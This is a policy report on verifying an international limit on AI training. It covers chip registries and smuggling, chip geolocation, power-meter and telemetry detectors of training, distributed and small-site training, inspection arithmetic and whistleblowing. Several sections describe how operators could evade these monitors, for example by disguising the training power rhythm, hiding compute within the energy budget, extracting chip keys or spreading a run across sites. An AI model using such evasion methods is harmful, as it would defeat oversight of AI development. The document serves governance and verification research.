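Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should rely mainly on tracking chips. They doubt that inspectors could find every data centre that matters. A developer might spread a run over clusters of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 MW, which is below the level at which satellite detection works well. A state might be able to power them with naval reactors instead of the public grid. The United States has at least 100 such reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

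Inspecting data centres is also a poor way to enforce an agreement restricting AI training, because most of them do not hold AI chips and some run classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to inspect. Inspectors who got inside would be looking for AI chips anyway, and those chips are made in fewer than 20 fabs, while there are tens of thousands of data centres.

This argument is persuasive for new chips, but a state would still have to search for the old ones. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of AI chips already exist without any central record, and that a lost chip is hard to find because it looks much like any other computer part. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if a state could register every new chip, it would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, but that this search would be the hardest part.

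The problem would ease a little over time, because chips sold before registration began would become a smaller share of the total. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, after one year the older chips would account for about 40% of all the computing power ever sold, and after two years 16%. But they would still work, and a strict agreement might limit new production, which would keep their share large.

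A state would therefore have to look for the old chips in other ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task, which would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Whistleblowing would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were, and interviews would depend on how well those people could lie. Server makers' records could supply a list of people to interview. Someone who bought 32,500 chips in servers of eight would have taken delivery of more than 4,000 servers.

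### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling is a practical test of how well a government can follow the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and enough for 20 of the example sites.

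The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations point to almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, though many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI had to guess what share of all smuggling investigators and journalists had detected. Its central assumption is about a quarter, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

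As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and the volume each might sell. It came to about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates have wide ranges, and the evidence for each may include some of the same chips.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to a front company, which passed them on towards China. The seller's paperwork would have shown a buyer outside China, and a registry based on it would have been just as misleading. The indictment says the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers, so an inspector who visited its premises should have noticed the problem.

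A physical count exposed a gap at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 across the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have had an innocent explanation, and the count could not show where they had gone, but it gave investigators a company to question. Regular counts under a registry might have revealed the shortage when it was still a few hundred chips.

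Inspections can also fail. A broker who called himself William said one $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch AI's list of allegedly smuggled chips excludes attempts known to have failed, but it still includes William's 2,400 chips.

Trade statistics can also point to smuggling. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country or officials classifying them differently.

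The smuggling evidence comes from a system with weak tracking. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to check how a buyer uses the chips after the sale and notice when they move through another country. The controls provide no way to do either. A registry with regular counts should work better, but it would still have to deal with the same buyers, who would have as much money and as many willing intermediaries as before.

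### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a private key, a secret number that identifies it. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The owner can slow the reply down but can't speed it up. A chip registered in Kuala Lumpur but installed in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, would need at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

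This check fails if somebody extracts the key. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer in the chip's place while the chip ran in Shanghai. H100s already contain a private key, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. They estimate that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof case could arrive sooner, perhaps after one or two years of development and another year of production and fitting. But technicians would need physical access to each existing chip to fit one, so the state would have to find those chips first.

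An owner could also disconnect a hidden cluster from the internet, so that its chips would not reply at all. The regulator would then know that the chips were missing, but not where they were. This would still be useful if the last registered owner had to explain every chip that did not reply. Ansari argues for a similar standard in protecting chips from interference, under which hardware that reliably shows tampering would be enough for inspectors, as it is in nuclear verification, even if a determined state could break in.

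Ansari also warns that time may be short. More ambitious controls built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

### Mining machines and tutors

Most bitcoin mining machines also come from a small number of manufacturers: Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, all founded in China. But the companies sold the machines without registration, and owners could resell them like any other equipment. In 2021 Chinese officials therefore searched for mines through electricity and internet records.

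Sales records would have helped most in finding mines that bought machines by the thousand, but the power companies already knew about those mines. The records would have helped much less in Jiangsu, where much of the equipment was probably graphics cards. Shops sell these cards to gamers, so a register of buyers would have listed mainly people who had never mined anything.

AI chips are better suited to a registry because they are expensive and have fewer lawful buyers. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about 31,000 dollars per chip, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips. Serial numbers and occasional inspections would add little to that cost.

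Private tutoring uses no specialised equipment that a state could trace from the factory. The nearest equivalent to a registered chip is a qualified schoolteacher, whose name and employer the state already knows and who can lose that qualification for tutoring illegally. A university student who works as a tutor has no teaching qualification to lose.

### Countries that buy chips and countries that make them

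A government can see the most when it controls the companies that design or make the chips. The United States could order Nvidia to hand over every sales record, whereas Epoch AI has to work from quarterly revenue. But the US government does not necessarily use that power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials cannot know how China uses its computing power unless they require sellers to identify their customers.

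A country that imports its chips must rely on customs declarations, foreign suppliers and inspections of its own data centres. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures suggests that customs declarations can miss a great deal. Importing countries would gain the most from a shared registry, since it would show which chips had entered their territory.

When a country makes its own chips, its government can track them more easily, but foreigners have a harder time. China can ask Huawei how many chips it has made and who has them. Outsiders have to estimate both, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese buyers as a group. Foreign inspectors would need access to the fabs to check a Chinese declaration, but only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include fab inspections.

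Beijing could not use Huawei's records to find out who has the smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese law does not forbid dealers from selling these chips, so the owners currently have little reason to hide them from their own government. They would have more reason if Beijing banned the AI training they bought the chips for.

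## Can inspectors tell training from other computing?

AI chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with a finished one (inference) or simulate the weather, and the building may look the same from outside in each case. If a ban covers training but permits inference, an inspector who follows a shipment of chips to a warehouse and finds them running still needs a second test to establish whether they are training a model.

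Officials looking for bitcoin mines rarely had to tell mining from other computing. A bitcoin ASIC can only mine, so a room full of running ASICs proved the offence. China had also banned all mining, so nobody had to separate lawful mines from unlawful ones. Graphics cards were the exception, because gamers also buy them. AI chips raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because they can both train models and run finished ones. A state could avoid the problem by closing every large AI data centre, but that would also shut down all the services that run on finished models.

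### Why training has a rhythm

In an ordinary training run, no chip can start on the next batch of data until all of them have exchanged their results from the last one. Engineers call this synchronous training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that the chips draw about 30% less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. The cycle repeats about once a second.

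The rhythm shows up in a whole building's electricity supply because the chips' power use rises and falls together. The total for 10,000 chips therefore varies 10,000 times as much as a single chip's, whereas if they fluctuated independently, most of the fluctuations would cancel out and the total would vary only about 100 times as much. At a 49 MW site like the earlier example, the load could swing by more than 10 MW every second.

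Inference lacks the regular rhythm of training because requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. The load may fluctuate as much as in training, or more, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies.

### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

The rhythm drifts because one overheated chip or congested cable slows all the other chips. A test that looked for a single fixed frequency found 98% of simulated training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method that physicists and sonar operators developed to follow a faint, drifting tone.

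A program cuts a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that piece. It then picks one frequency in each piece so as to make this score as high as possible:

score = (total strength at the chosen frequencies − total steps between frequencies) ÷ number of pieces

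Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, and moving to a neighbouring frequency counts as one step. A training rhythm scores well because it is strong and its frequency changes slowly. In an inference recording the strongest frequency jumps at random, so the program must choose either weak frequencies or many steps. One such recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, even when the rhythm varied widely. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The hourly or quarter-hourly readings that utilities use to look for bitcoin mines would average out the rhythm, so inspectors would have to fit a faster meter, perhaps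 by clamping it around a supply cable.

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the recordings. If p is the share of innocent recordings that score at least as high as the new one, they multiply a running total by

1 / (2√p)

and raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000. An average recording, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.7, while one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Five of the latter in a row would take the total from 1 to 3,125 and trigger an alarm within 25 minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method gave three false alarms.

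Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Most barely affected the detector, and some of the others more than doubled training time. The strongest disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs within a day. Longer metering would have caught almost none of the rest.

That disguise did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation. In a test on a very small language model, disguised training needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody has measured the increase at the scale of the earlier example, but if it were the same, the 90-day run would take about 174 days or need almost twice as many chips, which would make the site easier to find by other means.

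### What could fool the meter

All these results come from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real data centre. Real inference may be more regular than they assumed. For example, a company that uses a finished model to process millions of documents overnight may run the same cycle repeatedly.

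An alarm shows only that something in the building is drawing power in a regular cycle, so an inspector who treated every alarm as proof of training would sometimes accuse an innocent company. Repetitive scientific programs can also cause such a cycle. In measurements of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the chip's own power controls produced a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second.

Batteries could cause the opposite error. Data centres may install them to smooth their load and protect the grid, and a large enough battery would hide the rhythm of training from a meter on the grid side. The inspector would then need a second meter between the battery and the chips.

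Inspectors also cannot tell from the rhythm how large a training run is. Runs above and below an agreement's FLOP limit have the same kind of rhythm, so an inspector who detected training would still have to find out how much computation it used.

### Evidence from the chips themselves

Sensors closer to the chips give a clearer signal. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. The researchers recorded these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then trained a program to recognise AI training. The program classified 98.2% of half-minute samples correctly and wrongly flagged 3.1% of those that contained no AI training.

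Even so, most alarms could be false if few people break the rules. Suppose a cloud company takes one sample from each of 1,000 customers, ten of whom are secretly training models. It would probably flag all ten, but also about 30 innocent customers. Repeated samples would help, though an unusual lawful program might set off the alarm every time.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the program to recognise them. In the last round, the evader could study how the program worked. The program detected between 43% and 87% of disguises designed with this knowledge when it had not been trained on them. But on servers with several chips, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, because traffic between chips is hard to conceal. This is encouraging for inspectors looking for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips.

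The larger weakness is that the chips' owner controls the software and could send false readings. A cloud company can usually rely on readings from its own chips when it checks a customer, but a government checking the cloud company cannot. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware prevents false readings.

An external sensor avoids that problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The operator declares all the work that the chip will do, and the inspector records the current it draws during that work. A program then flags anything that differs from these recordings, so it does not need examples of every disguise. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false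 alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The weak point is the original recording. If the inspector forgets to include a permitted activity, that activity usually sets off constant alarms, which reveals the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. In one test, mixing just 18 training samples with 340 innocent ones made the program miss one type of disguised training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run some known training to check that the alarm still works.

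An alarm in this system means that the operator ran undeclared work, which might be a weather simulation. That may be enough if the agreement makes undeclared work a violation, or at least a reason for a visit. But Kimpson tested one small model on one chip. A company that serves many models to millions of customers would have to declare far more kinds of work and update the list often.

### How much hidden computing a meter would miss

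*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) deals with quantity. An operator declares a certain amount of work, and an inspector measures the total energy that the machine uses. This total is

energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead

The inspector knows the total energy used and the declared number of operations, but not the energy each operation takes. On an A100, that energy varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. Even for one common format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator whose declared work took 1.10 picojoules per operation could claim it took 2.19. For each declared operation, the difference of 1.09 picojoules could power two hidden operations at the lowest energy measured, 0.51 picojoules each.

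The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Allowing for both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is counted in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. Real operators may not be able to hide that much, but in an experiment the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

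If the inspector reran the declared work on trusted chips, the worst case would fall to about 34%. It would fall to 5.9% if the inspector could also assume that the hidden work used as much energy as the study's realistic AI calculations and that the chip was never cold and idle. But the rerun helps only if the inspector knows the original chips' clock speed, and no method for checking that is ready to use.

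At a site as large as Colossus 2, even 5.9% would equal about 66,000 H100s, which could finish the example run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. The percentage comes from tests on single chips and may not carry over to a whole site. Power meters are currently better for detecting a large training run than for limiting how much computing an operator could hide.

### What a ban on large training runs would not reveal

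Reinforcement learning is especially hard to classify. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. If the chips generate text for several minutes between adjustments, most of the process could look like serving customers, and the adjustments would be too infrequent for a detector tuned to a one-second rhythm to pick up. Kimpson and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning in their data centre simulation, so their detection rates are little evidence of how well inspectors could detect it.

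The two activities differ in whether the text goes to customers or back into the model, which a power meter cannot show but company records could. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing among customers, research and other uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Their sample disclosure includes the share of customer work that the company also uses for training.

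Small experiments are hard to see for a different reason. Developers try out ideas in short runs before using them in a large one, and the rhythm of these short runs is weak beside the rest of a data centre's load. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, small training and fine-tuning jobs take up a tenth of the AI load at both innocent and guilty sites, and the alarm threshold allows for them. Many small runs would also fall below the limits in the draft agreements.

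Research on algorithms, like tutoring, leaves even less to measure, because much of it is people thinking, talking and writing code. Yet a better algorithm lets a later training run achieve more with the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less restrictive over time even if everybody obeys it.

Measuring the finished model instead of the computation would catch some of this progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. But he lists advances outside pretraining among the things such a limit would miss, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

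### Could an outsider have confirmed Anthropic's delay?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve security and safety and was not responding to any incident (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expected this research to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

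Satellite images could not have confirmed the delay, because Anthropic's data centres would have stayed hot and busy serving customers. Chip records would not have changed either. Fast power meters might have shown that no very large synchronous run was under way, but only if inspectors had fitted them at every site where Anthropic rents chips. If the meters had detected a run, they could not have shown whether it was the postponed model, an update to an existing one or a large experiment.

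The cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic were better placed to identify training, since their records should show whether it had reserved a large block of chips for a single job. Power companies had similar knowledge of their customers during China's campaign against bitcoin mining.

People inside the company could have confirmed the most. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could make this estimate because Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access". Such an evaluator could look at the schedule of training jobs and ask the engineers what each one was for. But Anthropic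 granted this access voluntarily, and a company that meant to break a ban would have no reason to do the same.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. This broader pause would also cover the smaller experiments that Anthropic continued, but it would be harder to check than a delay to one large run. Inspectors would have to find out what hundreds of researchers were working on, relying on internal records and staff willing to talk.

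## How small or scattered can training become before it is lost from view?

Companies keep building larger sites for their best models, so the largest training runs should stay easy to find. A state that fears a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, faces a harder problem, because each year developers can reach any given level of ability with less computation, and so with fewer chips and less electricity. A run that fills a conspicuous site today may fit into an ordinary building in a few years, and a developer could also divide it among several buildings.

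### The largest run grows while a fixed ability gets cheaper

If trends continue, training clusters could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* That is about 200 times the power of the earlier example site, which used 32,500 H100s and 49 MW to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time because researchers keep finding better training methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* quotes an estimate that it falls about threefold each year. A later estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), is about sixfold. As one check, Ho and colleagues grouped models of similar ability and measured how much less computation the later models in each group had used.

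At the sixfold rate, the example site would need only about 8 MW after a year, with the same kind of chips and the same 90-day schedule. That is below the roughly 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. After two years, the site would need only 900 chips and 1.4 MW.

How small training can become depends on how fast training methods improve. In one calculation, Parshall assumes that they would improve only 1.5-fold a year under a strict international agreement, presumably because the agreement would hold back research as well as training. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for a fixed ability to become much cheaper. Better chips would shorten the times in the middle column.

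| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 50 MW to 10 MW | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 11 months | 15 months |
| Threefold | 18 months | 25 months |
| 1.5-fold | 4 years | 5 years 8 months |

The faster rates may not apply to small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: a new model design and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both save more computation in large runs than in small ones. Notable runs were growing about fourfold a year at the time, so some of the apparent progress may have come from their growth. A developer who tried to match today's models with a much smaller run might save less computation than the yearly rate suggests.

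### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders have to guess. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates had typically been too high.

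Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models if governments relied on it alone. He added that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

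Given this disclosure, two of the four draft agreements that set a limit would not ban most of Anthropic's training runs. They would forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP, which is at least ten times the size of most of Anthropic's. However, both would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, so many such runs would still need permission.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less computation than the proposal assumed, unmonitored clusters will sooner be large enough to exploit those methods.

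Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a developer using the better methods of 2026 would still need about 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, of the kind Anthropic had just called too high, but a state needs a figure for the specific ability it fears, which a typical figure for a company's whole range of models doesn't provide.

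### One run in several places

In a distributed training run, each site works on its own share of the data. The sites can combine results after every batch, which requires very fast connections, or exchange updates only occasionally. Epoch AI estimates that dividing a 10 GW run among 23 very large American sites would lengthen it by at most 5% and add less than 1% to construction costs. A developer could also divide a run among much smaller sites, though this would take some extra computation.

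Companies that have nothing to hide will probably keep using large sites. Epoch AI expects them to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power, because several sites mean more permits, more engineering and more connections that can fail. For training runs too large for one campus, it expects each site to draw hundreds of megawatts or more, enough that an outsider could still find it.

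Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could control computing power, think fears about distributed training are overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, however they divide it. A government could track what those companies buy. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share that information to detect anyone splitting a run among several of them.

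Their argument is strongest for the largest training run at any given time. It is weaker for a fixed level of ability, because more organisations can afford the run as it shrinks. Reinforcement learning may weaken the argument further, since this kind of training needs fewer exchanges between chips and so is easier to spread out. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that its effects were highly uncertain.

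### Sixteen chips on an electricity meter

Parshall asks how small a site a government could find using its own country's electricity records. The strictest draft agreement would require owners to register any cluster above roughly 16 H100-equivalents, so Parshall takes that as the smallest size worth looking for.

Such a site draws about 26 kW, including about 10 kW for cooling. In a house, that would be about 20 times the normal load, and the chips would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. Parshall therefore looks only at commercial and industrial customers.

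A training site with its own meter would stand out because its load barely changes between day and night. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, of which about 943,000 use more than 25 kW on average. Among buildings averaging more than 50 kW, Parshall counted those with a load factor (average load divided by peak load) above 0.9 in a typical month. Parshall found six in a measured sample of 796 and practically none in a model of the national building stock.

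Nobody knows exactly how many buildings have such a steady load. If the rate in the measured sample held for all 943,000 buildings, there would be about 7,100. The national model implies about 14. A national agency could send inspectors to all of them even if the higher number is right.

A site inside a larger electricity user is much harder to find, because the meter records only the total and 26 kW may be a small part of it. Parshall assumes that utilities would notice if the host's load rose by more than a fifth above its usual level. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to add 26 kW without exceeding that threshold. Billing records cannot show which of them hold chips, so inspectors would have to visit them.

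Measurements further up the network would not narrow the search much at present. In Parshall's tests with recordings from two research campuses, monitors upstream of the customer's meter could often detect a load of this size, but ordinary equipment also set off alarms. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, so one false alarm a day on each would give utilities about six million a month to investigate.

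### Counting the visits

By Parshall's estimate, a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over sites of this size would need 131 of them for two years. Suppose that inspectors choose among the 235,000 candidates at random and make 2,649 visits a year, or 5,298 in all. The inspection formula introduced earlier gives the chance of finding at least one site:

1 − (1 − 5,298/235,000)^131 ≈ 0.95

The inspectors would visit only about 2% of the candidates and, on average, find three of the 131 sites. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

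A smaller run is harder to catch because it has fewer sites to find. At 10^25 FLOP there would be only 13, and inspectors would need to make 24,112 visits a year, covering a fifth of all the candidates in two years, for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Size of run | Sites of 16 chips | Visits a year | If half the visits to a real site fail | If inspectors don't know the size of the sites |
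|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |

Larger sites would be easier to find, because fewer buildings could handle their load. A developer trying to evade detection would also gain little by hurrying. Finishing in half the time would require about twice as many sites, so inspectors would have half as long to search but twice as many sites to find.

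Parshall estimates that the longest training run worth starting under a strict agreement would take about two years. If a run took much longer, a developer who started later with better methods and cheaper chips would finish first. If chips and methods kept improving and spending kept growing at today's rates, the limit would be about four and a half months.

As the compute needed for a fixed ability falls, the inspectors' work steadily grows. Suppose an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today. At the sixfold rate, it would need 10^25 FLOP after 15 months, and the number of visits would have risen ninefold. At the 1.5-fold rate, a government would have more than five years to prepare for the same increase.

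### The conditions behind these numbers

Parshall's counts apply only to a government searching its own territory with meters it can trust. They exclude sites that generate their own electricity, and chips hidden inside declared data centres, which would need separate inspections.

The government also needs legal power to read customers' meters and enter their buildings. American courts allow administrative warrants for inspecting businesses, but a law would still have to authorise thousands of visits a year to companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

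The law has to ban unregistered clusters, so that inspectors don't have to prove what the chips are doing. Sites of about 16 chips would be borderline. A site just below the limit would be lawful on its own, so inspectors would need evidence that it was working with other sites.

The figure of 235,000 candidates depends on utilities noticing any load that adds more than a fifth to a customer's usual consumption. Without that check, inspectors might have to choose among all 943,000 buildings that use more than 25 kW. Catching the 10^26 run would then take about 10,600 visits a year, which is four times as many as with the check but still about a third of OSHA's total.

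### The people at each site

Dividing a training run among many sites also involves more people. Each site needs a host, and repairs at the 131 sites would keep one or two technicians busy full-time. Spreading the sites over a wide area makes them less conspicuous on any one part of the grid but requires more technicians.

Tip-offs, like successful inspections, become less likely as the run shrinks. Suppose three people know about each site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it during the run. The chance that at least one person reports is 98% with 131 sites (393 people) and 32% with 13 sites.

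Real people would not act so independently. A developer would choose people it trusted, and an electrician who sees a room full of servers has no particular reason to suspect an illegal training run. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave less public information. They recommend whistleblower programmes to complement physical searches, and five of the eight proposals they compare include whistleblower protection.

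Employees of AI companies know most about large runs, but speaking out has been risky for them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

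A ban on frontier training would partly solve that problem, since an employee who reported a secret run would be reporting a crime. But whistleblower law might not cover that employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's new AI law narrowed the group of people it covers. In September 2026, New York's attorney general made reporting easier by inviting AI workers and others to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

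### Does detection fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that as smaller training runs become dangerous, finding hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to become unworkable. Inspectors can keep monitoring the chips in a known building however low the limit goes, and a registry can still track new chips from the factory. But as the limit falls, more buildings could hold a hidden site. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads of about 0.1 MW. If inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the chips that owners choose to declare.

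Parshall calls the search "tractable if not perfect" even for sites of 26 kW, a quarter of that size. The two studies differ partly because Koopmanschap and Barten consider international agreements, in which the state being observed may not cooperate, whereas Parshall assumes a government with full access to its own grid. Koopmanschap and Barten also count a search as successful only if every site above the limit is known, while Parshall's inspectors need to find just one of the sites used in a training run.

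Finding one site is a reasonable goal when a run needs 131, because each site is evidence of a larger project. As computing needs fall, the two definitions converge. A run of about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly below the strictest limit in the draft agreements, could be done in two years at a single site with 16 chips. To have a 95% chance of finding it in that time, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the 235,000 candidates, or about 112,000 a year. That is nearly four times OSHA's total, and they would need even more visits if they sometimes missed the chips in the right building.

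For a government policing its own territory, Parshall has the better case at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^25, the search would need almost as many inspections as OSHA carries out, or more if some visits fail. Below that, Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that searching buildings would no longer work, and a government would have to depend mainly on chip records and informants.

How soon a state loses sight of training depends on how fast training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions such as bans on research could slow the fall in the computing power that training needs. Such restrictions might keep inspections workable for longer, but the state would then have to enforce a ban on work that a few people can do with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips.

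## Does finding a site stop the activity?

The Chinese government found most of the country's large bitcoin mines in 2021 and ordered the power companies to switch them off, and mines closed within days. By October 2025, with the ban still in force, mining had resumed and China had about 14% of the world's hashrate, behind only the United States and Russia.

### How much mining came back

Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China's hashrate in October 2025 at about 145 exahashes a second (EH/s). An exahash is a million trillion guesses. The electricity this takes depends on how efficient the machines are, which miners measure in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy needed for a trillion guesses. At 20 J/TH, the load would be

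145,000,000 TH/s × 20 J/TH = 2.9 billion watts, or 2.9 GW

The 20 J/TH figure is an assumption, because nobody has published the mix of machines in Chinese mines. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, gives 14–17 J/TH for modern machines and estimates that those above 25 J/TH lost money at the low bitcoin prices of early 2026. Canaan's newest machine needs 12.8 J/TH, according to FintecDaily's *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (2026). Bitcoin's price hit a record in October 2025, so many older machines were probably worth running, especially on cheap power. An average of 20 J/TH is therefore reasonable. The load would be 2.0 GW at 14 J/TH and 3.6 GW at 25 J/TH, and cooling would add a little.

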